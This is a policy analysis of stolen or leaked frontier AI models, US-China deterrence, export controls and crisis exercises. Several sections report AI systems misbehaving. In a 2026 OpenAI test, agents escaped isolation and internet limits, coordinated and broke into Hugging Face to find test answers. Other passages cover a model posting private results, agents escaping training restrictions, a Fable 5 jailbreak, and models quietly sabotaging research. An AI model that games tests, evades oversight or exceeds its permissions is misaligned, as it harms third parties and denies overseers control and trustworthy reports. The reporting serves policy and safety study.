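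Whether a thief keeps benefiting from a stolen model depends largely on computing power. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis estimating that the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14%. A Chinese copy of an American model would therefore probably fall behind again, and the American government could wait if it expected this. But the gap may narrow. AEI's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* mentions a Chinese model released in June that may match Anthropic's Mythos in cybersecurity and was reportedly trained on Chinese chips.

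The two governments may also disagree about how much a lead in AI matters. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world than about reaching AGI. A government with those priorities has less reason to fear an American lead. But if Washington thinks a few months' lead will decide who dominates the century, it may treat the theft of a model as a strategic defeat while Beijing sees it as ordinary industrial espionage.

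Secrecy delays the leader's alarm, but it can also prevent a deal. Suppose the leader believes its chance of winning has risen to 90%, when the rival's hidden copy has kept it at 60%. The leader will reject any deal that gives it less than 80. The rival knows its own chance is 40%, so it will reject any deal that gives the leader more than 70. No deal satisfies both, although several would if both knew the truth. This is Fearon's problem of private information. The rival could reveal its copy, but the leader would then look for the intruder and change its plans.

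A state that steals a model has good reason to avoid a crisis while its power is still growing. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that Fearon's and Powell's models predict this restraint, with rising states keeping the peace so that they can grow stronger. But they add that some weak, rising states have gone to war anyway, including Germany and Japan in the Second World War.

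Two nuclear powers would each lose far more than 10 in an open war. If each stood to lose 60, the combined loss of 120 would exceed any possible shift, and fighting would never be worthwhile. Sabotage would do much less damage. If sabotage and the likely retaliation caused combined losses of 6, a shift of 7 would be reason enough for it, assuming that sabotage settled the matter as a war would. That assumption is generous, but the comparison suggests that a government alarmed by a theft is more likely to respond with hacking than with military force.

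### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal for keeping the peace between AI powers relies on sabotage being easy. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state close to superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the system. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate them, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project before it succeeds, and if every state knows this, none will make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

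A government could attack a rival's AI project in escalating steps. The first is spying on a developer's staff and messages, followed by covert sabotage, such as making a training run go slightly wrong. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then physical strikes, and finally wider hostilities. Data centres are hard to protect. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, and insiders and hackers might still get in. To keep the standoff stable, governments would explain these steps to each other, place data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that rivals could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service.

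The theft of weights appears on the ladder as covert sabotage, which is odd because the original model keeps working and the thief gains a copy. Hendrycks and colleagues are fairly relaxed about theft by a superpower. They consider security strong enough to prevent it implausible, and warn that trying to build it would increase the risk of escalation and drive away foreign researchers. Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. Hendrycks and colleagues would instead build defences against terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, because the public release of a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction may be far more dangerous than a rival state having a copy.

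On this view, deterrence could survive a secret theft by a superpower, because the thief would still need large data centres to gain a decisive advantage from the model, and the victim could attack those data centres. After a public leak, many small actors would have the model but no large data centre to threaten, and some of them might not care about retaliation. Governments would then have to rely mainly on controlling chips.

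Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that developers could announce that they have hidden backdoors in their weights, whether or not they have. A thief could then never fully trust the copy, but the developer's own customers might not fully trust the model either.

### Can a state see what its rival is doing?

MAIM depends on each side knowing roughly how advanced the other's AI is, but AI progress is hard to observe. Satellites can find a new data centre, but they can't detect a better training method that makes an old one several times more productive. A data centre using a stolen model for research looks much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. A theft makes progress even harder to judge, because the thief's published models no longer show how capable its best AI is. A government could therefore sabotage a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one.

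Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on espionage and, later, on AI inspectors that examine a site and report only whether it complies with the rules. They describe the inspectors as speculative. Espionage is available now, but a government often can't reveal what a spy has learned without losing the spy, so it has difficulty justifying an attack to anyone else.

MAIM is also less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate for an attack that everyone would notice, whereas under MAIM they threaten to attack a project that has harmed nobody yet, based on an estimate of what it might become. This is the preventive action that the commitment problem predicts. There is also no obvious point at which to attack, since AI improves in steps and each one may seem too small to justify it.

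The victim of covert sabotage may mistake the damage for a bug, because training runs are unpredictable. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage for the attacker, but a state that doesn't know it has been attacked won't be deterred from trying again. An open attack sends a clearer message but carries a greater risk of war. Either kind of attack may only delay the victim, which keeps its researchers and can restore a deleted model from a backup.

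Preventive action can be tempting, but governments sometimes accept a large shift in power because every way of stopping it looks worse. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It didn't attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

### Security orders and control of developers

A government has more influence over its own companies than over a rival. After a theft, it can order the developer to tighten security and help it do so, which protects future models but not the stolen one. Hendrycks and colleagues write that intelligence agencies know how foreign hackers work but seldom tell private firms. They also want the law to allow more thorough background checks on staff.

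A government could also take over the developer. An American version, modelled on the Manhattan Project, would have the state direct chips and researchers to a single secure site to build superintelligence first. Hendrycks and colleagues object that satellites would easily spot the site and that China would not wait for the project to succeed. A takeover after a theft would carry the same risk. The leading country might intend it as a defence against further losses, but a rival that had been reassured by having its own copy of the model would see a new bid for monopoly.

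Governments can get much of this control without owning anything. According to Compliance Week, an executive order of 2 June 2026 told US agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days with a model before release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI the same month to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* calls the result a de facto licensing regime. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* points out that the government had to improvise with powers meant for other purposes because Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law.

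### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline in June 2026

The most drastic use of these powers so far followed a deliberate release, not a leak of weights. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

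Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says the letter contained no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had heard of a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later said this information came from a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

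David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, agreed that a warning about a jailbreak had come first but blamed Anthropic's response, saying that Amodei had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it. Albergotti (2026) reports this in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* and cites an unnamed source for a second motive, the White House's suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) relays a report that the government also suspected such a group of having already used the jailbreak, but says it was unclear what evidence supported this.

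The letter has never become public, according to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*, so the government's full reasoning is unknown. Both sides say a jailbreak report prompted the order. The danger of the jailbreak is disputed, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling it minor. There is too little evidence to treat the story about China as an established cause.

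The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and faster reports of misuse. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

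The case shows that a government can act against a model within days of its release, on unpublished evidence. The order took effect quickly because Anthropic controlled access to the model. If a foreign state had stolen the weights, the same order would have cut off customers and defenders around the world while the stolen copy kept running.

### The distillation dispute

The dispute over distillation is a better guide to how the United States and China might deal with a theft, because Chinese companies allegedly took something from American ones and the two governments had to respond to each other. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect its models' answers. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, and Google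 described similar attempts on Gemini.

Just Security reports that commercial go-betweens ran large networks of accounts and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated ones to hide them. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once, and when Anthropic closed some, others replaced them within hours. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, mostly about programming and the use of software tools, while DeepSeek had Claude grade answers so that it could train its own model to reason. These figures come from the companies that say they were the victims. Outsiders also cannot easily measure how much the Chinese models improved as a result.

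The American response has since included a White House memorandum and a bill in the House, H.R. 8283, and China has threatened countermeasures. Just Security's own proposal is more detailed. It would put pressure on the three Chinese companies in stages:

| Stage | Measure | What it would reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add the companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List | American chips and other goods that need an export licence |
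| 2 | Declare a national emergency over the theft of AI capabilities | American cloud computing, the go-betweens, and individual executives and engineers |
| 3 | Block the companies completely | Firms they own, and foreign cloud providers that keep serving them |

At each stage, the government would state what the companies had to do to reduce the pressure, since the aim is to change their conduct. This makes sense for distillation, which continues as long as the companies keep querying the model. In September, American agencies were still accusing Chinese firms of it. A theft of weights is over once the thief has the file, so sanctions could not stop it, but they could punish the thief, discourage another theft or limit the use of the copy.

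If China retaliates, Just Security expects it to restrict exports of critical minerals, as it has done before, rather than target American AI companies, which sell little there. The United States has hardly any capacity to separate heavy rare earths, which it needs for many advanced products. It also risks being accused of hypocrisy when it complains, because American developers trained their own models on material from the internet, often without permission.

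A government that wants to impose sanctions also has to show who was responsible. American companies had records of the accounts used to distill their models, yet deciding what to do still took months of argument. After a secret theft of weights, investigators might have only traces of an intruder who had tried to look like someone else.

### How much export controls can do

After a leak, export controls on models work differently from those on chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, with a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training. The Trump administration cancelled the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect. Under such a rule, a government can punish a company for sending its weights abroad, but it can't recall a file that has already left the country. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward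 and Rogoyski, 2026) compares the rule with American efforts in the 1990s to stop the export of strong encryption, which largely collapsed by 2000 because people could copy and share the software at almost no cost.

Chips are physical objects, so a government can at least try to keep track of them. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that chips should estimate which country they are in by timing signals to known landmarks, and shut down if someone moves them to a forbidden one. Chips could also need to be reauthorised regularly. These features wouldn't stop a determined state from running a stolen model on the chips it already has, but they could limit how many copies it runs.

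Existing export controls on chips are often evaded. A senior American official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips, and Chinese companies have also used data centres in Southeast Asia. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that developers' better methods, weak enforcement and a fast-growing grey market have undermined the assumption that chips are a permanent bottleneck. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop the spread of frontier AI at all. But even imperfect controls can matter for months, and a stolen model may stay ahead for only that long.

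### What the two sides could offer each other

Talks between the United States and China could help each government understand what the other fears, but they have had little success so far, partly because the two sides mean different things by AI safety. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, which draws on first-hand experience of unofficial meetings, reports that Chinese policymakers and people in the industry are mainly concerned with existing issues such as American chip restrictions and rules on content. The two governments have since agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which they could use to talk after a leak.

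China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests the United States could offer China tightly controlled access to Mythos in return for restraint. It also predicts calls for stricter chip controls, which China would see as a breach of the understanding the two countries reached at Busan in October 2025.

Controlled access to an American model would be a weak offer because the United States could withdraw it at any time, as it did with its allies' access to Fable 5. China would therefore have little reason to give up anything lasting in return. Chips already delivered and weights that China could run itself would be worth more because they would be hard to take back, but they are also what Washington least wants to hand over. After a theft, China would already have the weights, so controlled access would be worth even less. Chips would still be valuable, and so would a promise not to sabotage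 Chinese data centres, if China could believe it.

### States without a frontier developer

Most governments have no frontier developer to protect or take over. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, and developers there built all fifty of the top-ranked models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Other countries buy access from companies that answer to a foreign government.

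The suspension of Fable 5 showed these countries how quickly they could lose that access. Businesses and public bodies in allied states lost the model without warning and usually had no contractual right to compensation. The French president said European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that such countries may turn to Chinese AI. CEPA's *Mythos danger false alarm* says European and Asian customers are already looking for less erratic suppliers.

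Woodward and Rogoyski describe a state that can't use the best models for defence, while attackers use jailbroken or open-weight models against it. A secret theft would make this worse, because the thief might attack hospitals and banks in a country whose government didn't know the model had been stolen. Washington might restrict foreign access in response, as it did in June, and so deprive the country's defenders of the tool they most needed. They would be better off after a public leak, at least in theory, because they could download the model like everyone else. But their government would have to decide whether to authorise its use and risk a dispute with the United States.

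Almost none of these states can build a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections that each leading model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027, and the cost keeps growing. Even the most ambitious national programmes depend on other countries. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, but it uses American chips and had to accept American conditions, including limits on its cooperation with China.

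A more modest option is to run open-weight models on domestic machines for government and essential services. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, plus tens of millions a year for people who can test and operate the models. They advise governments to keep their own lawful copies of the weights, because the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models and China might stop publishing them.

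Such a model would handle much everyday defensive work, including sorting through security logs and checking code, but it would be weaker than the best closed models. In a joint British and American test in July 2026, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same results.

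Satellite navigation is an older example of this kind of dependence. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. It promised its allies reliable service, but Europe built Galileo anyway. Russia revived its own system and China built another, and the three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski expect AI to lead to the same duplication, because a state that controls something others need can't easily convince them that it will never cut them off.

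## When the model that gets out can act on its own

Governments can threaten or bargain only with people who have something to lose, and a leaked model running as an agent may have no such person behind it. An AI agent is a model inside a program that lets it run code, use websites and act on the results, often for hours or days, without a person directing each step. Whoever started it may have stopped watching it, or may never have known what it could do.

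An unsupervised copy still needs chips. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs a cluster that rents for about $1,500 a day. If nobody paid for it, the copy would have to earn the money or take over other people's machines, as criminals already do in LLMjacking. It is still conjecture that a frontier model could keep itself running this way for long. But agents have already done damage for days before their operator noticed, as OpenAI found in July 2026.

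### When nobody is in charge

The threat of punishment discourages people from causing harm they can foresee, but someone who gives an agent a harmless task may not foresee any. If the agent works from hijacked computers, investigators who trace the attack will find another victim. The organisation under attack also can't negotiate if it doesn't know the attacker's aim.

Confusion between states about who is responsible could be dangerous. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this wasn't a deliberate attack. If a company had run the agents itself, its government could at least question the company. If the agents ran on leaked weights, the government might not know who had started them,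 and its rival would have little reason to believe a denial.

Each holder can also change the model, by retraining it or connecting it to new tools, so the developer's test results may no longer describe it. Even an unchanged copy may behave worse than the commercial product, because some of the model's restraints are in the software around it. After the July attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the systems around it during a hacking test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, though this is the company's own figure for a single kind of test. A thief who copied only the weights would not have that software, and might not bother to replace the parts that restrain the model.

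A copy can also become more capable after the leak. In early 2025, researchers showed that about 1,000 worked examples were enough to teach an existing language model to reason at length before answering. Anyone could then try the method on models that developers had already published. A developer's estimate of its model's abilities may therefore be accurate on the day of the leak but too low a year later.

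### Who is likelier to lose control

Some people who work on AI safety expect outside users to lose control of a capable model before its developer does. Most research on controlling AI assumes an operator who wants to stay in control and takes at least basic precautions. Developers usually fit that description, even when racing competitors, because they have the staff, the money and a great deal to lose. Once the weights are public, thousands of people may run the model, and some will take no precautions. In 2023 an anonymous programmer, apparently willing to risk serious harm, set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It did no serious harm.

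The number of outside holders of a model can matter more than how careful each one is. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a 5% chance of losing control of a model in a given year, and that each outside holder has only a 0.1% chance. If there are n holders and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses control that year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 10% for 100 holders, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000.

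Some of the harm from outside holders' mistakes also falls on other people. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) compares damaging AI incidents to fires, which can start with one untended campfire and spread a long way. He expects such incidents to keep happening, even where people try to prevent them.

Other researchers think loss of control is mainly a problem for developers. The calculation above counts every failure equally, but a failure at a developer would probably be worse. Developers have the most capable models and the most chips to run them on, and they increasingly use those models to build the next ones. Transformer describes how a model used this way could quietly sabotage research by altering numbers or hiding inconvenient results. Researchers who hold this view also expect developers to see dangerous behaviour first and to warn everyone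 else before weaker models catch up.

That warning depends on developers disclosing what they see, and nobody has agreed which behaviour should count as an alarm. Transformer reports that an unreleased OpenAI model posted its test results on GitHub despite an instruction to keep them private. OpenAI withdrew the model, improved its safeguards and resumed using it internally, but did not tell the public until at least ten weeks after the event.

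People who are relaxed about open-weight models reply instead that wide use brings earlier and smaller warnings. Somebody will misuse weaker models if they are open to everyone, but the models' limited abilities will limit the damage, and society can respond before stronger ones arrive. If only a developer's staff use a model, its capacity for harm can grow without anyone outside trying the worst requests.

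This reply assumes that the early accidents are small, that people notice them and that governments act within months. It is least convincing for biology, where a single accident could be a catastrophe. It also applies better to a steady series of open releases than to a leak, because a leak can give many people the most capable model in existence at once, before accidents with a weaker version have warned anyone.

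### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known case of agents acting against their developer's wishes happened inside a developer, but during a test with reduced safeguards. Someone outside the developer who had a copy of a model might run it that way every day, so the case does not settle the argument.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It meant the agents running these models to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions, shared what they had learned and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. No human had told them to do so. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

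METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). The agents were active inside Hugging Face for around two and a half days. Hugging Face said the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed related to such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

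The agents' reasons would have been very hard to guess from outside. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most agents already had the answer they needed but believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. It didn't, so the attack didn't improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part because they judged the activity unethical. Another hesitated, then went ahead after a different agent posted "GO".

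The models ran on OpenAI's computers and reached Hugging Face over the internet. Their weights did not leak, and OpenAI's detailed account describes no attempt to copy the models elsewhere.

### What the developers did next

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI's alarm came three days later. Its investigators linked it to the attack on 20 July, and OpenAI (2026) told the public the next day. The company could have known much sooner, because in late May one of its teams had seen agents using the internet without permission. But the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't understand what this meant.

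The first reactions were cooperative. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, praised OpenAI for its help. OpenAI argued that the same abilities could help defenders find weaknesses first. Delangue saw the attack as a reason for broad access to AI. In November he still defended open models and put the risk of an existential catastrophe at "close to zero". Exame notes that this estimate is a personal opinion, and his company's business depends on people sharing models.

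OpenAI stopped the test runs, then deactivated and encrypted the research model and cut off researchers' access to it. By 29 July it had brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research to examine what had happened.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records, where it found the three break-ins by Claude models. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* adds that one model had tried to access money without permission and uploaded malicious code to a software repository. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor whose entry *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) also lists Meta's models. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence on the details.

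On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood published theirs. The independent investigation was limited because the records missed some of the activity, and the investigators had a vast amount of material to read and used other AI agents to help.

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". In response, it delayed its frontier training runs and paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful results, on the latest models it intended to release. It gave the abilities of its coming Astra model as a separate reason for stronger safeguards. Under a new rule, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI had not been monitoring the agents' reasoning in these tests. It says the monitoring system it was using by late August would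 have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, but by then it had used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitoring.

Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's new safeguards soon failed in practice. On 20 September, according to a later complaint by the state of California, an agent escaped its restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stopped it. Within days, the company paused other training and tool use for its most capable models.

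### Investigations, an accord and a hotline

Politicians and officials did a good deal in the months after the attack. Only some of it has a documented link to the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Link to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | "Pacing the Frontier", the letter from AI companies' staff | Came a week after OpenAI's disclosure, but concerns automated AI research |
| Summer | Bills in Congress on suspending or shutting down dangerous models | No stated link |
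| August | Investigation by Alabama | The OECD's monitor says the incidents prompted it |
| 25–26 September | US–China channel for AI incidents | No stated link, though commentators use the attack to explain why it is needed |
| 29 September | White House accord with AI companies | No stated link |
| October | California's subpoena to OpenAI | OpenAI replied that it would provide information about the attack |
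| 16 November | California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Expressly based on the attack and similar incidents |

The two bills include controls over AI models, but these controls would not stop a stolen copy. The Frontier Act would let the government suspend work on a model, including its internal use, if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow down or shut off their systems.

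The most direct legal response is California's lawsuit against OpenAI. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calling the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The state claims that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions and that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms a whole community. It also alleges that OpenAI had disclosed 27 cases of lost control but told investigators about more than 80. Not all of those cases were successful attacks, and no court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

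California wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the two named defendants would owe only $400,000 in total. A court could count violations differently, but the other demands probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

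The White House accord is voluntary. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that it commits companies to finding and fixing safety problems but doesn't require them to report anything to a regulator. No federal law specifically requires such reports either. According to a view quoted in Transformer, even the three state laws on AI safety probably wouldn't have required a report on the Hugging Face attack. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is designing ways to report AI incidents but has no power to enforce them.

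These gaps make the hotline with China less useful, because a government can pass on only what it knows. Lee and Hedlin see a different problem in China, where the government has broad power over technology companies but splits oversight of AI among several agencies.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements on the hotline. The wording is nearly the same, and the main difference is that Washington writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where Beijing writes "AI". The passages on the hotline don't define "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether the term would include a stolen model, and who would answer at each end.

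In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel should let the two countries promptly warn each other of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The details of the channel were still open when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that day. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. At the summit, Trump also said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

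### What would be different after a leak of weights

OpenAI could stop its agents because they ran on its own machines. It ended the test runs, locked away the research model and began training later models to behave better. After a leak, the developer could take the same steps, but they wouldn't affect copies held by other people. To stop those, someone would have to find each running copy and persuade or force the owner of the chips to shut it down.

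OpenAI could shut its agents down but was slow to do so. The agents first got unauthorised internet access on 26 May, and the alert that led to the shutdown came on 19 July, 54 days later. The September run continued for two hours, even though staff then had better monitoring and a recent reason to worry. An outside holder with less monitoring would probably take longer to notice, and one who didn't care might never check.

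It would also be harder to establish who was responsible. Hugging Face could reconstruct what the attackers had done, but the public learned that the agents were OpenAI's only after OpenAI checked its own systems. Investigators learned from OpenAI's records of the agents' reasoning that the agents were after a test score. If the same model had been running on leaked weights, an unknown holder would have had those records, if they existed at all. California could sue OpenAI because it knew the agents were OpenAI's. After a leak, the original developer might be the only party a court could find, even if somebody else had started the agents.

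Most holders would struggle to match the scale of the attack. It involved hundreds of agents, and the ones that drove it used an enormous amount of computing power. A state or a large company could pay for that, but a small group with one rented cluster would have to run fewer agents or have each one do less reasoning.

The agents' habits are more likely to carry over. OpenAI traced the attack partly to its models' training, in which they had learned to keep going on tasks that seemed impossible, look for ways to cheat and accept instructions from other agents too readily. A copy of the weights would keep those habits until its holder trained them away, and a holder who wanted a persistent hacking tool might prefer to leave them in.

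Hugging Face's defence would also work against a leaked model. Its staff detected and contained the attack before they knew where it came from, with the help of an open-weight model on their own machines. They didn't need to be able to shut the attacker down. But Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security team, and many of the hospitals and small businesses that a leaked model might attack don't have the staff or machines to do the same.

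## What crisis exercises and written scenarios have found

No government is known to have had to decide what to do about a frontier model that was stolen or that anybody can download. But some officials have practised similar decisions in crisis exercises, and a few writers have described month by month how such a crisis might unfold. The exercises have people with relevant experience make decisions under time pressure, while the writer of a scenario decides what every side does.

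### How an exercise works

RAND runs a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". By October 2025 it had held 52 of them, using nine scenarios, according to Girven, a RAND researcher who works on the series. Players had spent a combined total of more than 1,400 hours in the exercises, which works out to about 13 to 14 people per two-hour session. RAND now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds, according to the web page of its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

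The players need no preparation. In the usual version, 10 to 16 people act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser, who runs the meeting. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. An expert briefs the players on a crisis. They ask questions, discuss options that their imaginary staff has prepared, and recommend a course to the president. The scenario then jumps forward, usually to something worse, and the players go through the same steps again. At the end they look back at their first advice.

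Notetakers record the discussion. RAND's analysts then compare several runs of the same scenario to find which judgments the players' advice depended on and which tools and plans the players wished they had.

This method can reveal which options experienced people think of under time pressure, what facts they ask for and where they disagree. It can't show how likely the crisis is, because RAND chose it. It also can't show how often a real government would pick a given option, because the players are not a representative sample and risk nothing by being wrong. Girven describes the aim as preparedness, not prediction. RAND also writes the second half in advance, so the same events follow whatever the players recommend. The players learn what the crisis really was, but not whether their advice would have worked.

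### Robot Insurgency, and the question of whom to blame

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) contains the finding that matters most for a leak, although its scenario doesn't include one. The paper reports on four runs that began in spring 2025. Current or former US officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four sessions, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. One session had only officials, while in another, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts.

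The story begins with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, which kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks happen around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the players learn that AI agents did it without human direction. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

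In the first half, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspect | Response the players favoured | Relations with China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and get ahead of Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan | Confrontation |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | China should join |
| AI agents that nobody controls | Lock down networks before the agents spread | Fast, close cooperation |

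The United States could hardly mobilise against China near Taiwan and ask China for help with shared networks in the same week, so players in every run wanted the government to get better at tracing AI attacks quickly.

RAND had left the culprit unknown and asked participants about attribution, so it isn't surprising that they discussed it. The more informative result is that the best responses to different culprits were incompatible, so the government couldn't combine them while it waited to learn more. Leaked weights would make this problem worse, because many more people could have started the agents.

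The players found some steps that made sense whoever was to blame. They would strengthen the defences of essential services and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they doubted the government could carry out a targeted shutdown, because they didn't know which machines were most at risk and would need the cooperation of the companies, some of them foreign, that make and run those machines.

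The players also said that if they couldn't rule out further attacks, they would lean towards stronger responses and towards prevention, even when prevention caused disruption. A government that has lost track of a stolen model would be in a similar position, because it couldn't tell whether the thief had finished using it.

In the second half, the players wanted to strike back at the agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Some players wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. In all four runs, the players wished they had entered the crisis with a back channel to China about rogue AI. The two governments have since agreed on a channel for AI incidents.

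The four runs were not exact repeats, because RAND adjusted the scenario and the options slightly between them. But attribution divided the possible responses in every group, including the one made up entirely of officials, so the result probably doesn't depend on who took part.

### Two Moonshots, and how much a lead is worth

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of an exercise in which players first hear that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then says it has already passed a threshold it regards as AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

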